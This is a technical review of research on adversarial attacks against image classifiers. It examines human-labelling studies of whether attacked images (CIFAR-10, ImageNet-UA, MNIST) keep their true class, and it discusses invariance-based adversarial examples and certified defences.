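The estimates come from only three raters, all members of the team that was trying to explain its own model's limit. They knew that every image came from a successful attack. Expecting damage could have made them report low confidence more readily, even if they didn't know the model's answer, and low confidence made an image more likely to be classed as invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images into a public quiz so that others could check the estimates.

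The result also comes from pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. An animal's head in such a picture may cover only a few dozen pixels, and a slight change of shading can remove an ear or suggest a beak. Larger photographs hold more detail that would contradict the change. The standard ImageNet test has a tighter limit as well, 4/255, and the share of invalid images there is an open question. The study attacked a single model with a single kind of norm, so it doesn't give a rate for robust models in general. (The milder attacks used in adversarial training can produce invalid images too, as one example in the paper shows.)

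In an earlier study, *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) attacked the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with larger changes, up to 0.1 per pixel value (about 25/255). They recruited 99 people online, who each sorted 25 pictures into the ten classes. One group saw unaltered photographs, and the other two each saw a set of attacked versions, both made with PGD within the 0.1 limit.

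The two attacks differed in one step. After each PGD update, one attack raised the picture's structural similarity (an automatic measure of how alike two pictures look) to the original to make the change harder to notice, while the other lowered it to mislead people as well as the network.

| Pictures shown | People's accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91% | 4.45 |
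| Attacked, similarity raised | 79% | 3.98 |
| Attacked, similarity lowered | 36% | 3.04 |

At three times the standard limit, even an attack designed to be inconspicuous lowered people's accuracy by 12 points. Both attacks targeted the same network and stayed within the same limit, so the gap between 79% and 36% shows that the limit alone determines little about what people see. The result also depends on which of the permitted changes an attack makes.

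Sharif and colleagues scored people against the original label, so the answers outside the 36% did not necessarily name the network's class. The drop in confidence suggests that many of these pictures were ambiguous rather than deceptive. The team got a clearer change of class with handwritten digits. One member edited 75 digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average, until the network misclassified them and people seemed likely to as well. The 69 people who saw these digits gave the original label only 3% of the time, with an average confidence of 4.19, so they were evidently reading them as different digits with little doubt.

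The obvious alternative measures of distance also have problems. Sharif and colleagues found pairs of pictures with different subjects that scored high on structural similarity. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment on when people first notice that an image has changed. Neither pixel norms nor structural similarity matched people's judgements, and the best approximation, a norm based on the cubes of the pixel changes, still left a lot of variation. People can also notice changes that are much too small to make them see another class, so even a measure that perfectly predicted when people notice a change wouldn't show where labels change.

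More recent evidence of how people label images attacked at 8/255 is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a November 2024 lecture at EPFL where Fort showed the audience two attacked CIFAR-100 images. The attacks targeted a version of the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence, which Fort co-invented. The model classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, and most of the audience agreed with it.

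Fort concludes that the field may need to reconsider counting every changed answer within 8/255 as a failure. His two examples show that a class can change within the standard limit on a second dataset and a very different kind of model, but not how often this happens there. He chose the pictures himself, and the audience picked from a short list of classes, which Dujmović and colleagues found can inflate agreement with a machine.

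## Which non-Lp attacks keep the label and how that is checked

An L∞ limit of 8/255 caps how much each pixel value can change. The budget of a non-Lp attack instead limits a list of settings. The later version of ImageNet-UA, the benchmark of non-Lp attacks by Kang and colleagues, has nineteen attacks, and its medium budget is 0.5 for fog, 15 for snow and 0.25 for a smooth warp. These figures don't show whether a dog in the picture would still look like a dog. That depends on what each kind of attack can do to an object, and ultimately on what people see in the altered picture.

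### How each kind of attack can remove a class

Fog, snow, masks and patterned noise cover the object. They take information away and rarely supply any about a different object, so when they do destroy a label, the image is usually ambiguous. How much they destroy depends on how transparent the cover is. If a cover $m$ has opacity $a$, each pixel value becomes

$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,m$$

A difference of 100 brightness levels between a dog and the lawn behind it shrinks to 50 at $a = 0.5$, which is still easy to see, and to 2 at $a = 0.98$, where the dog is no longer visible. But a successful attack doesn't need a thick cover. In the 2019 version of the benchmark, Kang and colleagues found that snowflakes became fainter as the attack optimised them, and that the faint flakes exposed more errors than heavy random snowfall.

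Besides the smooth warp, one of the nineteen attacks twists the image into small whirlpools, and another cuts it into blocks and shifts them. Colours and textures survive, so a zebra should remain recognisable by its stripes even when its outline is lost. A strong warp mostly produces ambiguous images, but it can produce a deceptive one when two classes differ in shape or proportion. For example, a warp that shortens a limousine may make it look like an ordinary car.

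Recolouring doesn't change the label for most classes, because a blue truck is still a truck, but it can where colour helps to define the class. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) shows an ImageNet photograph of a green lizard that one attack has tinted an unrealistic red. It is still plainly a lizard, but ImageNet has several lizard classes, and colour is one of the clues that separate them. A careful viewer might now choose a different species, which would make the image deceptive. Another attack, in ImageNet-UA, whitens everything except the edges of objects, which would make a leopard hard to tell from a jaguar.

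Some non-Lp attacks can draw almost any pattern. The JPEG attack in ImageNet-UA, for example, alters the frequency coefficients from which the JPEG format rebuilds small patches of a picture. Those coefficients can describe nearly any image, so the attack, unlike fog, can draw a sharp stripe. With a large budget, it could probably draw features of another class when attacking a robust model, much as a pixel attack does. Consistent with this, training a ResNet-50 against L2 attacks helped it more against the JPEG attack than against any of the other seven main attacks in the benchmark.

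An attack called Mix blends the photograph with one of another class and optimises the blend's strength at each pixel. At full strength, a pixel comes entirely from the other photograph. With a big enough budget, Mix can therefore produce a deceptive image against any model, whether or not the model's gradients are perceptually aligned.

An attack that searches over a generator's input is the least constrained, since it can replace the whole object. Depending on the generator, the result may be a convincing image of another class or a shape that nobody can identify.

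### The checks in ImageNet-UA

In 2019, Kang and colleagues defined an unforeseen attack as one that the designer of a defence doesn't know about and that does not change the true label "according to an oracle or human". To keep to this definition, they capped each attack's budget at the smallest one that either pushes the accuracy of an adversarially trained model below 25% or "yields images which confuse humans".

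The rule doesn't specify how many people must be confused, or on how many images. If the model's accuracy falls below 25% first, human confusion doesn't affect the limit. Read literally, the rule also sets the largest budget at the first one that confuses people, though the last budget before that would be safer. Kang and colleagues add that a model's accuracy can stay above zero on images that confuse people, so a network trained on an attack may recover some labels that viewers can't.

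The later version counts any permitted alteration of an image as adversarial if it changes the answer of a classifier that was right about the original. This definition doesn't require the true label to stay the same, so Kang and colleagues checked that separately with a human study of the benchmark's eight main attacks at their medium budgets.

The raters were recruited through Surge, a data-labelling platform, and were paid five cents per label. Four people rated each image by answering a multiple-choice question about its class or marking it as too corrupted, and the majority response was used. Each answer took four seconds on average. The classes came from a subset of ImageNet, which the paper describes as having 200 classes in one place and 100 in another.

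The Gabor attack adds a texture of short wavy stripes, Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons, Pixel makes the image blocky, Elastic warps it smoothly, and Wood adds rings like those in timber. Glitch greys the image, divides it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels separately within each bar. The last column of the table below is the remainder after subtracting the two published figures.

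| Attack | Original class | Corrupted or ambiguous | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Pixel | 92.6% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Wood | 91.4% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% | 3.8% |

Kang and colleagues report an average of 91.2% for attacked images, although the eight rows average 90.75%. They conclude that the attacked images keep their meaning. That is a fair reading for seven of the eight attacks. The exception is Glitch, which does most of its damage by making images ambiguous.

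All the published shares are multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 images per row. If so, chance alone could move a share near 92% by about 2.4 points either way, so the table isn't precise enough to rank the other seven attacks.

The remainder must consist of images on which the vote went to a wrong class or reached no majority. It averages 4.8% for attacked images and is almost zero for unaltered ones. Some of these images may be deceptive, but Kang and colleagues don't report which wrong classes people chose or whether the model had chosen them too. Oddly, the raters also marked 4.2% of the unaltered photographs "corrupted", but only 0.6% of those altered by the JPEG attack. Perhaps different raters handled different batches. If so, other raters might have marked some images in the remainder "corrupted", and vice versa.

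The instructions probably raised the share of correct answers. They told raters that one of the offered labels was present in the image and asked them to avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary. A rater who could make out only traces of an animal therefore had good reason to pick the label that fit them best.

The study also leaves out the attacks that seem most likely to change a label. It has no results for fog, recolouring or Mix. The raters saw only medium budgets, although ImageNet-UA also reports scores at a high budget, where the limit for snow rises from 15 to 25 and the limit for the warp doubles. Kang and colleagues don't name the classifier that the attacks targeted, but the sample pictures in the paper come from attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50. If the raters saw pictures made the same way, their answers are weak evidence about attacks on robust models, whose gradients let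 an attack draw features of another class.

Even so, images that no longer show their original class are unlikely to explain most of the failures in this benchmark. Averaged over the eight attacks, a ResNet-50 trained against L2 perturbations of norm 5 gave the original label on only 13.9% of attacked images and failed on the other 86.1%. For invalid images to make up half of those failures, more than 43% of all attacked images would have to be invalid, but people failed to confirm the original class on only about 9%.

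### Masks that people can see through

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested covering on its own by laying a pattern of geometric shapes, inspired by the masks in some CAPTCHA puzzles, over photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The pattern's opacity was 0, 64, 96 or 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Six people sorted 25 images at each level into the ten classes, with no time limit, and their average accuracy was above 93% at every level.

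At the highest level, $a$ in the formula above is about 0.5, so half of the original contrast remains under every shape. Zimmerli and colleagues also used a collection chosen for its visually distinct classes. A viewer who can make out only part of an object may still recognise it among ten very different options, but might fail if the options were ten breeds of dog.

The sample is small, with six people and 25 images giving 150 answers per level, so 93% accuracy means about ten mistakes. That is still enough to show that this mask leaves the label intact on nearly all such pictures. Ordinary classifiers did much worse. The best models tested missed about 13% at the highest opacity, but they ran on the whole collection while people saw only a sample, so the comparison is between two averages.

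Unlike fog or snow in ImageNet-UA, this attack doesn't use any model's gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues picked a mask that had already fooled some models unusually often, and didn't adjust it to cover the ear or wheel that identifies the object in each photograph. An optimised mask of the same opacity could cover those parts, and might lower human accuracy by more than a few points.

### Labels that come from a generator

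The generator attack by Song and colleagues has only the requested class to serve as a label. It searches for a list of input numbers $z$ that makes the following sum small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z,y_s)) \;+\; \lambda_1\, d(z, z^0) \;+\; \lambda_2\big(-\log c(y_s \mid g(z,y_s))\big)$$

Here $g(z,y_s)$ is the picture that the generator produces for the requested class $y_s$. The term with $f$ is small when the attacked classifier assigns the picture to the target class $y_t$. The term with $d$ grows when $z$ moves beyond a small range around its random starting point $z^0$. This term is mainly there to keep the results varied, since the search might otherwise find the same picture every time. The term with $c$ is small when an auxiliary classifier, trained alongside the generator, still assigns the picture to the requested class.

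There is a statistical reason to distrust the requested class. The attack keeps only pictures on which the classifier disagrees with the request, and a disagreement can arise because the generator drew the wrong thing. Let $g_0$ be the share of pictures in which the generator draws another class, and $c_0$ the share of properly drawn pictures that the classifier misreads. If an attacker simply sampled pictures at random and kept the disagreements, the share caused by the classifier would be about

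$$\frac{(1-g_0)\,c_0}{(1-g_0)\,c_0 + g_0}$$

If the generator and the classifier each have an error rate of 1%, about half of the disagreements between the requested label and the classifier's prediction come from generator errors. If the classifier's error rate falls to 0.1%, that share rises to about 91%. The requested label is therefore least reliable on the pictures that an attack selects, and it becomes less reliable on them as classifiers improve.

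Song and colleagues' search does better than random sampling because it looks for the classifier's mistakes and uses the auxiliary classifier to avoid the generator's mistakes. They argue mathematically that most of the resulting pictures should be valid, but the argument relies on strong assumptions, so they also had people check the pictures. Five Mechanical Turk workers labelled each picture, or chose "N/A" if it showed no proper class, and the majority vote decided. To test this method, the workers also labelled ordinary handwritten digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes were right.

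Song and colleagues attacked two classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that small alterations cannot change certain answers. For each classifier, they made 1,000 pictures meant to show each of the ten digits, all of which fooled the classifier. People confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% of the pictures for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. The rates were only 48.3% and 57.3% for pictures meant to show a 1. They were about 81% for 7 and above 90% for most other digits.

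A 1 is a single stroke, so a small extra mark can turn it into something else, which may be why people rejected so many of the pictures meant as 1s. Without the human check, around half of the errors counted on 1s would have been pictures that the classifiers may have read correctly. Song and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with the classifier on the rejected pictures, so it is unknown how many were deceptive and how many were ambiguous.

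They ran the same check on adversarially trained networks, using handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and faces sorted into female and male. They chose these tasks because workers can judge the labels more easily than those of CIFAR-10. With 100 pictures for every pair of requested and target classes, workers confirmed the requested class in 85.2% of the digits, 84.2% of the house numbers and 91.1% of the faces.

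The bird-or-bicycle contest of Brown and colleagues would have accepted fewer of these pictures, because its judges must be unanimous. It also avoids many difficult cases, because birds and bicycles have no intermediate forms in everyday life and the ban on partly covered objects excludes most of the changes that fog, snow and masks can make. Its labels are therefore very reliable, but they cover only a narrow set of pictures.

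### Looking unaltered and keeping a class

Papers on unrestricted attacks often report that the altered pictures look natural, which is different from keeping their label. A digit can look artificial and still clearly belong to its class. In Song and colleagues' tests, people confirmed the requested class in 86.6% of the digits made to fool one certified classifier. When the same kind of picture appeared next to a genuine digit, people picked out the artificial one 76.8% of the time.

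Fazlija and colleagues studied appearance on a larger scale. They took 2,966 ImageNet photographs and ran six unrestricted attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Three of the attacks change colours:

- SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image.
- cAdv recolours regions with a network built for colourising photographs.
- NCF recolours regions with colours that are realistic for such objects.

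The others use diffusion models. DiffAttack adds PGD-style steps while a diffusion model is producing the picture. ACA converts the photograph into a compact internal code, alters the code and turns it back into a picture. AdvPP draws pictures at random from a distribution with two factors:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{vic}}(x\mid y_t)\; p_{\text{dis}}(x\mid x_0)$$

The factor $p_{\text{vic}}$ is large for pictures that the attacked classifier assigns to the target class $y_t$. The factor $p_{\text{dis}}$ is large for pictures that keep the meaning of the original $x_0$, according to a generative model trained on harmless changes. So whether the attack keeps the label depends on how well that model has learned which changes are harmless.

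The 346 participants passed tests of colour vision and comprehension, and each then rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fazlija and colleagues called an attack imperceptible only if they had positive evidence that the average ratings of real and altered photographs lay within 0.2 points of each other, because failing to find a difference wouldn't prove that the ratings were the same.

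| Attack | Success against the robust model | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90.2% |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4% |

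All six attacks failed by a wide margin. AdvPP had the smallest gap between real and altered pictures, at 1.1 points, but it fooled the robust model on only about one photograph in twelve. NCF fooled the model on almost every photograph, but people found its pictures the least convincing.

Participants in the study weren't asked what the pictures showed, so these ratings can't settle how many labels changed. A viewer can be certain that a picture of a lizard has been recoloured and still recognise the lizard. The more serious problem is that an attack could change the label completely and still get a perfect score. If it replaced a cat with a flawless picture of a dog, viewers would rate the picture "definitely real".

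The question of whether an image keeps its true label matters most for ACA. Fazlija and colleagues describe its results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly. NCF's garish colours look worse but may be less likely to change the label, since recolouring an object preserves its shape.

Automatic measures of image quality can't replace human viewers, even for judging appearance. NCF had the best combined score of the six attacks on seven such measures, nearly the reverse of the human ranking. The number of pictures may explain part of this, because the Fréchet distance, one of the seven measures, tends to be worse for small sets, and NCF produced about 2,700 successful pictures while AdvPP produced about 240.

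### How little people have labelled

People have directly labelled very few large non-Lp attacks on robust models. Kang and colleagues asked people for the class but didn't name the attacked model. Zimmerli and colleagues also asked for the class, but they didn't compute their masks through any model. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a robust model but asked only whether the pictures looked real. Of the four groups, only Song and colleagues both attacked adversarially trained networks and had people name the class, and they used digits and faces. None of this work gives the rate at which non-Lp attacks computed through a robust classifier change the label of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

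Studies in the wider literature on unrestricted attacks often don't have people check even the quality of the images. Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers don't evaluate image quality at all, and that many others rely only on automatic measures.

### Machines as judges

A model that could predict what people would see in an attacked picture would fill this gap cheaply. Fazlija and colleagues paid about a sixth of a cent per picture to use GPT-4o, which accepts images as well as text, while Kang and colleagues paid 20 cents per picture for four human labels.

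The last column of the table above shows how well GPT-4o judged whether pictures were modified. It rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real and recognised most of the pictures from four attacks as modified. But it gave AdvPP pictures an average rating of +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people gave them −0.52. It also did poorly on ACA. GPT-4o therefore works well on crude recolouring but fails on the most careful attacks, where a judge is most needed.

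GPT-4o could miss an alteration and still name the object correctly, so its failure to notice alterations is only indirect evidence about labels. In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, GPT-4 did name classes, but its votes were pooled with those of three other labellers. Newer models may well do better than these two, but only a comparison with human labels on the same attacked pictures could establish that.

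Ordinary image classifiers are also unreliable for checking whether an attack kept the label, because an attack computed for one network often affects others and can fool the classifier doing the checking. Song and colleagues gave other classifiers the digits that had fooled an adversarially trained network and that people had confirmed as valid. Those classifiers disagreed with people on 5% to 23% of the digits, depending on the classifier, and on 15% to 37% when the attack also added noise of up to 0.3 per pixel value. Using them to check labels would have meant rejecting many valid attacks.

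Kang and colleagues measured the same effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used one network to generate the eight main attacks and tested the resulting images on others. One of the source networks, a Swin variant, was adversarially trained. The "random version" of an attack makes the same kind of change to the image without optimising it.

| Pictures shown | ResNet-50 | ViT-small | ConvNeXt-V2-tiny |
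|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.2% | 78.5% | 82.1% |
| Random version of the attacks | 56.4% | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| Attacks on another ordinary network | 42.1–43.2% | 57.3–60.0% | 67.3–67.7% |
| Attacks on the robust network | 37.0% | 53.3% | 65.3% |

The attacks on the robust network lowered the accuracy of all three other networks the most. One explanation is that robust networks rely on features that many networks share, so changing those features affects the other networks too. Another is that these images had lost their original class more often, in which case some of the answers counted as errors were right. Neither accuracy against the original label nor a machine judge that relies on the same shared features can distinguish these explanations.

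Human labels could show whether the attacked pictures keep their true label, and they are affordable. Fazlija and colleagues have published all 6,924 pictures that fooled their robust model. Collecting four class labels for each picture would cost about $1,400 at the rate Kang and colleagues paid.

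## Invariance-based adversarial examples

The attacks described so far try to change the model's answer, and people then have to decide whether the change was a mistake. An invariance-based attack instead alters the image until people give it another label, while the model's answer stays the same. Neither robust accuracy nor the rescoring by Bartoldson and colleagues counts that unchanged answer as an error.

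### From identical scores to a bounded definition

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) gave invariance-based adversarial examples their name in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. An ordinary network discards information between the pixels and the class scores, but they built a fully invertible RevNet, which turns an image of $d$ numbers into $d$ outputs from which the image can be recovered exactly. The network uses some of these outputs as class scores and ignores the rest when it picks a class. For a 224 × 224 color photograph and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 149,528 of the 150,528 outputs would have no influence on the predicted class.

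The attack takes the scores $s$ from image A and the remaining outputs $r$ from image B, then runs the network $G$ in reverse:

$$x' = G^{-1}(s_A, r_B)$$

The resulting pictures looked like image B but had exactly the same scores as image A, so the classifier gave them the same probabilities as image A for all 1,000 classes. The network's accuracy was comparable to that of standard networks. Its ImageNet error rate was 29.5%, between those of ResNet-50 (24.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%). A gradient-based attack that approximately matched the scores had the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152, so the invertible design was not the cause.

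Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the cross-entropy loss. Once a few features predict the label, the loss does little to make a network use any others. To demonstrate this, they added one pixel to each handwritten digit in a training set, in a position that indicated the class. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors while the pixel was there. When they removed it, the network misclassified 73.8% of the digits, although every digit was still fully visible.

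Under one definition, $x'$ is an invariance-based adversarial example if the oracle gives $x$ and $x'$ different labels but a chosen output of the network is the same for both. This can be the output of an inner layer, the list of scores or the final class. The definition does not limit how much $x'$ can differ from $x$.

Tramèr and colleagues, whose group includes Jacobsen, consider only the final class, and for that purpose they need a limit. Without one, the attack is trivial. Suppose that a classifier misreads a single 3 in the MNIST test set as an 8. That 3 would be an invariance-based example for every 8 that the classifier reads correctly, about a thousand of them, although nobody had altered anything. (A whole list of scores is much less likely to match by accident.) For a correctly classified image $x$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, they therefore require

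$$F(x') = F(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x') \notin \{\mathcal{O}(x), \bot\}, \qquad \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon$$

The perturbation budget also affects whether an error counts as invariance-based or sensitivity-based. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a 5 as a 3. Compared with a genuine 3 that the classifier reads correctly, the picture is an invariance-based example, because the true label has changed but the classifier's output has not. Compared with another 5 that the classifier reads correctly, it is a sensitivity-based example. Jacobsen and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the two kinds can coincide when there is no budget. With a budget, only originals close to the picture count, so it may be only an invariance-based example if there is such a 3 nearby but no such 5.

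Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give a geometric case in which each attack finds adversarial examples that the other misses. Points lie on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and a point's class is the sphere it lies on. Each point has 500 coordinates, but a slightly defective classifier uses only 490 of them to calculate the point's distance from the centre, which it compares with a threshold between 1 and 1.3. The classifier is almost always right on random points because the ten missing coordinates usually contribute little to the distance.

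An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can stretch the ten coordinates the classifier ignores until the point's total length is 1.3. This changes the point's true class but not the classifier's answer, because the other 490 coordinates stay the same. Moving a point along the inner sphere can't change the answer either, since the measured length never exceeds 1. On the outer sphere, the attacker can shift length into the ignored coordinates until the classifier answers "inner", but can't bring the point to the inner sphere without changing the answer. A sensitivity-based test that keeps points on their own sphere would therefore reveal no errors on inner points, and an invariance-based test would reveal none on outer points.

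### Why one budget cannot fit every alteration

A budget is meant to separate alterations that keep the class from alterations that change it. That works only if the distance agrees with the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image of the same class as $x$ is closer to $x$ than every image of another class:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x,x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x,x_2) \quad\text{whenever}\quad \mathcal{O}(x_1)=\mathcal{O}(x)\neq\mathcal{O}(x_2)$$

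The pixel norm of a change to an ordinary photograph does not reliably indicate whether the true label has changed. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, a change with an L2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. In another, a change with a norm of 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. Random noise with the same norm is imperceptible in both photographs.

They write the length of the smallest alteration that changes the class as

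$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Suppose that $\varepsilon^*$ is 19 for the goldfinch, and that the bird is still easy to recognise under random noise of length 25. A training budget of 15 does not cover the noise, so the model may change its answer there. A budget of 30 covers the noise but also trains the model to answer "goldfinch" for the pineapple. A budget of 22 has both problems, because it includes the pineapple but not the noise.

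Giving each image its own budget doesn't solve this, because both alterations start from the same photograph. It would help with a separate problem, the variation in $\varepsilon^*$ between images. For example, some pairs of handwritten digit classes need much smaller alterations than others.

A better distance might seem to be the answer. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. One half of the proof builds the classifier from the distance:

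1. Pick one correctly labelled example of each class.
2. Measure the distance from a new image to each of these examples.
3. Give the new image the label of the nearest one.

If the distance is aligned, a new image of a cat is closer to the cat example than to the example of any other class. The nearest example therefore always has the right label, so one labeled example per class is enough to solve the whole task. Conversely, we can build an aligned distance from a perfect classifier by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 if it doesn't.

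The lemma rules out a perfect distance, but not one that is better than pixel norms. A perfect distance would have to place a photo of a cat in the dark closer to every other cat photo than to any dog photo. A distance could fail that test on many pairs and still place the pineapple further from the goldfinch than the noise is.

Tramèr and colleagues call the relation between the two kinds of error a fundamental trade-off. The trade-off applies to models that learn to give the same answer throughout a region whose shape doesn't fit the class. A classifier that agreed with the oracle on every input would make neither kind of error.

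### Redrawing handwritten digits

To find out whether existing robust models make such errors, Tramèr and colleagues needed alterations that change a digit's class within the models' budgets. Their first attack uses the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels have changed, whatever the size of each change. Starting from an 8, for example, it works as follows:

1. Collect the training digits of every other class, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
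2. Make many variants of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. These changes should not alter what the digit is.
3. Find the variant that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the published example it is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half of the full range, and group them into clusters.
5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates, and some of them contain changes that the new digit doesn't need.
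6. Use a generator network trained on digits to score how plausible each candidate is as an example of the new class, and choose among the candidates by that score.

The last three steps halve the number of changed pixels on average. Successful alterations changed a mean of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

The second attack uses the L-infinity norm and is simpler. It finds a suitable variant from a chosen class (always 7 or 4 if the original is a 1), then moves every pixel value of the original towards that variant by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also redrew 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

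None of these methods uses a model. Human labels are expensive, so the team collected one set and used it to test every model. An alteration counted as successful if people gave the image a new label, whether or not a particular model's prediction changed.

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Of the 100 unaltered test digits, 98 got the same label from everyone who saw them, and more than 90% of viewers agreed on the other two. For altered digits, Tramèr and colleagues required 70% of viewers to agree on a label.

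| Permitted alteration | Made by | Digits with a new human label |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (L0) | Algorithm | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel value | Algorithm | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel value | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel value | Algorithm | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel value | Hand | 88% |

The figure for the L0 attack is uncertain by a few points. The paper's text divides the 100 digits into 55 with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107. An earlier version, which Jacobsen and colleagues presented at a 2019 workshop, has 48 with a new label in the text and 55% in the table. For the 0.3 limit, it has 14 in the text and 21% in the table. Perhaps the tables count every digit whose most common label changed, while the lower numbers include only those that meet the 70% rule.

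At a limit of 0.4, the algorithm changed the true label of 37% of its digits, while a person using an image editor changed 88%. The algorithm therefore misses most of the label changes that the limit allows, and its success rate is only a lower bound on how many are possible. The two methods differ much less at 0.3, so raising the limit to 0.4 seems to make a large difference to what a person can draw.

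People also need to label the algorithm's output before anyone can use it. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, concluded that the algorithm doesn't label its pictures correctly. This is unsurprising given the human study. A picture should keep its old label if the alteration failed and get a new one if it succeeded, and the algorithm has no way to check which happened. Rauter and colleagues asked ten people to label 500 of the pictures and used the most common answer for each.

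The paper doesn't report how often people and the algorithm disagreed. Its evidence comes from further training an ordinary network on the pictures. The network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9% when it was trained with the algorithm's labels, but only to 95.0% with the human labels.

### How models answer when the digit has changed

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six models on the digits that people had relabelled. One is an undefended ResNet-18, and two were adversarially trained with PGD. The other three are ABS, Binary-ABS and L0-sparse. ABS learns what each digit looks like and compares new images with that. Binary-ABS does the same after turning every pixel black or white, and L0-sparse defends against changes to a few pixels.

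| Model | Agreement with people, few pixels | Agreement, 0.3 | Agreement, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| PGD, L-infinity budget 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| PGD, L2 budget 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |
| L0-sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |

An asterisk marks alterations outside the limits the defence was built for, so those figures show how the model behaves but don't count as breaking the defence. Agreement is generally higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 because a larger alteration changes the model's answer more often.

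Binary-ABS is the clearest example of how such an error can arise. It rounds every pixel value below 0.5 down to 0, so an attacker can draw an extra stroke on a black background in a grey of 0.4. People see the stroke, but the rounding erases it before the model classifies the image. The same rounding protects the model from faint noise. Under the standard test, Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% at a limit of 0.4, but it disagreed with people on 92% of the relabelled digits within that limit.

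The network trained with PGD at a limit of 0.3 had a robust accuracy of 92% at that limit. But when 100 digits were altered within the limit, people gave 21 of them a new label, and the network was wrong about all 21. If those 100 digits are typical, the network can classify at most 79% of digits correctly under every permitted alteration. The share could be as low as 71% if the 8% of digits that fail the standard test don't overlap with the 21% whose label changed.

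The comparison with the undefended model is less reliable. The column for 0.3 covers only 21 images, so 33% means seven images. The result also depends on which undefended model is used. The 2019 workshop version reports the same figures for the robust models on the few-pixel attack, but its undefended model agreed with people on only 54% of those digits, slightly less often than two of the robust models, and on none of the digits altered by 0.3.

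Networks that differ only in their training budget provide better evidence. Tramèr and colleagues trained one design with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that the networks agreed with people on the relabelled digits less often as the budget rose. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended one. The effect also extended to changes larger than the training budget. A network trained at 0.2 gained almost no protection against PGD at 0.3, keeping the original label on only 6% of digits, but it was more vulnerable than an undefended network to changes of that size that altered the true class.

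Rauter and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with their own two networks, which again shared one design. On 100 hand-altered images from the earlier study, the ordinary network agreed with people 80.0% of the time and the adversarially trained one 57.9%. The adversarially trained network did better against PGD, with a robust accuracy of 88.9% compared with 0% for the ordinary one.

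### A certified model that must be wrong

One network with a certified defence, published in 2019, provably keeps the original label on 87% of the MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel value. Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 digits that their algorithm had altered within the same limit, including those that people still gave the original label. The network gave the original label on 96% of them, but its answers matched people's on 63%, according to the paper's results section (the introduction has 60%).

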